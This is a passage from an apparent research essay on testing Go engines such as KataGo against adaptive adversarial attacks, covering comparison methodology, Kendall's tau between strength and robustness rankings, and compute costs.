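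Each engine also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. The vision transformer looked nearly safe from KataGo's adversary until Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary against it. A ranking based on the original adversary would mostly show how closely each engine resembles KataGo.

A study should measure strength and robustness at the same settings, preferably several. The four-engine comparison in Go instead compared the strength of complete engines with the robustness of networks without search. Giving each system the same number of visits is not always fair either, because a large network takes longer per visit than a small one. A comparison could report results both at equal visits and at equal time per move.

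The test should use the rules the engine normally plays by, or the report should give results under both those rules and the test's. Timbers and colleagues' Go adversary kept playing until the board was nearly full, then won because the scoring did not remove dead stones, much as in the pass attack on KataGo.

If a test uses an examiner engine to determine which moves are mistakes, the examiner should be unrelated to all the engines being compared. If no unrelated engine exists, two examiners from different families are better than one, and researchers can report how often they disagree.

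Finally, the comparison needs enough engines. With four, two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24. With ten, they would produce a tau above 0.5 only about one time in 40, but ten is still too few to tell a true tau of 0.6 from one of 0.8 with much confidence. The choice of engines matters as much as the number, because a set that runs from beginner to champion will show high agreement on almost any sensible measure. The set should also include several engines of nearly equal strength, with tau calculated separately for those.

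### Whether separate tests are worth the cost

Even if strength predicts most of the result of a robustness test, a separate test can be worth the computation, because winning matches doesn't imply low exploitability. In Rudolph and colleagues' experiments on small games, the learning methods that produced less exploitable players also did better in matches. This gives some support for relying on strength alone, but Rudolph and colleagues reason from low exploitability to winning, and relying on strength would require inferring low exploitability from winning.

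Kendall's tau gives a rough idea of how often ratings would be wrong about which of two engines is more robust. The share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings is (1 + tau)/2. If tau between strength and robustness were 0.8, the higher-rated engine would be the more robust one in 90% of pairs, and if it were 0.5, in 75%. Most of the exceptions would probably be pairs of engines close in strength, which people have the most trouble choosing between. For example, KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024 were almost equally strong in ordinary play, but only the December network often lost to one of the cyclic adversaries.

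Even a tau of 1 would only give the engines' order. The best engine could still lose 5% or 95% of its games to an adversary trained against it. Anyone who has to rely on an engine against hostile opponents needs to know this loss rate, and only attacking the engine can measure it.

Retraining adversaries against each engine takes a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Tseng and colleagues used 293 V100 days to retrain an existing adversary against KataGo's May 2024 network and 409 against the vision transformer. At about 350 V100 days each, three such attacks on each of ten engines would take roughly 10,500, about a quarter of the 41,500 used to train the May 2024 network. Testers can save much of that compute by starting with published adversaries, known positions and consistency checks. An engine that loses badly to a published adversary isn't robust, so testers who only want to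 find a robust engine can save the retrained attacks for engines that pass these first tests.
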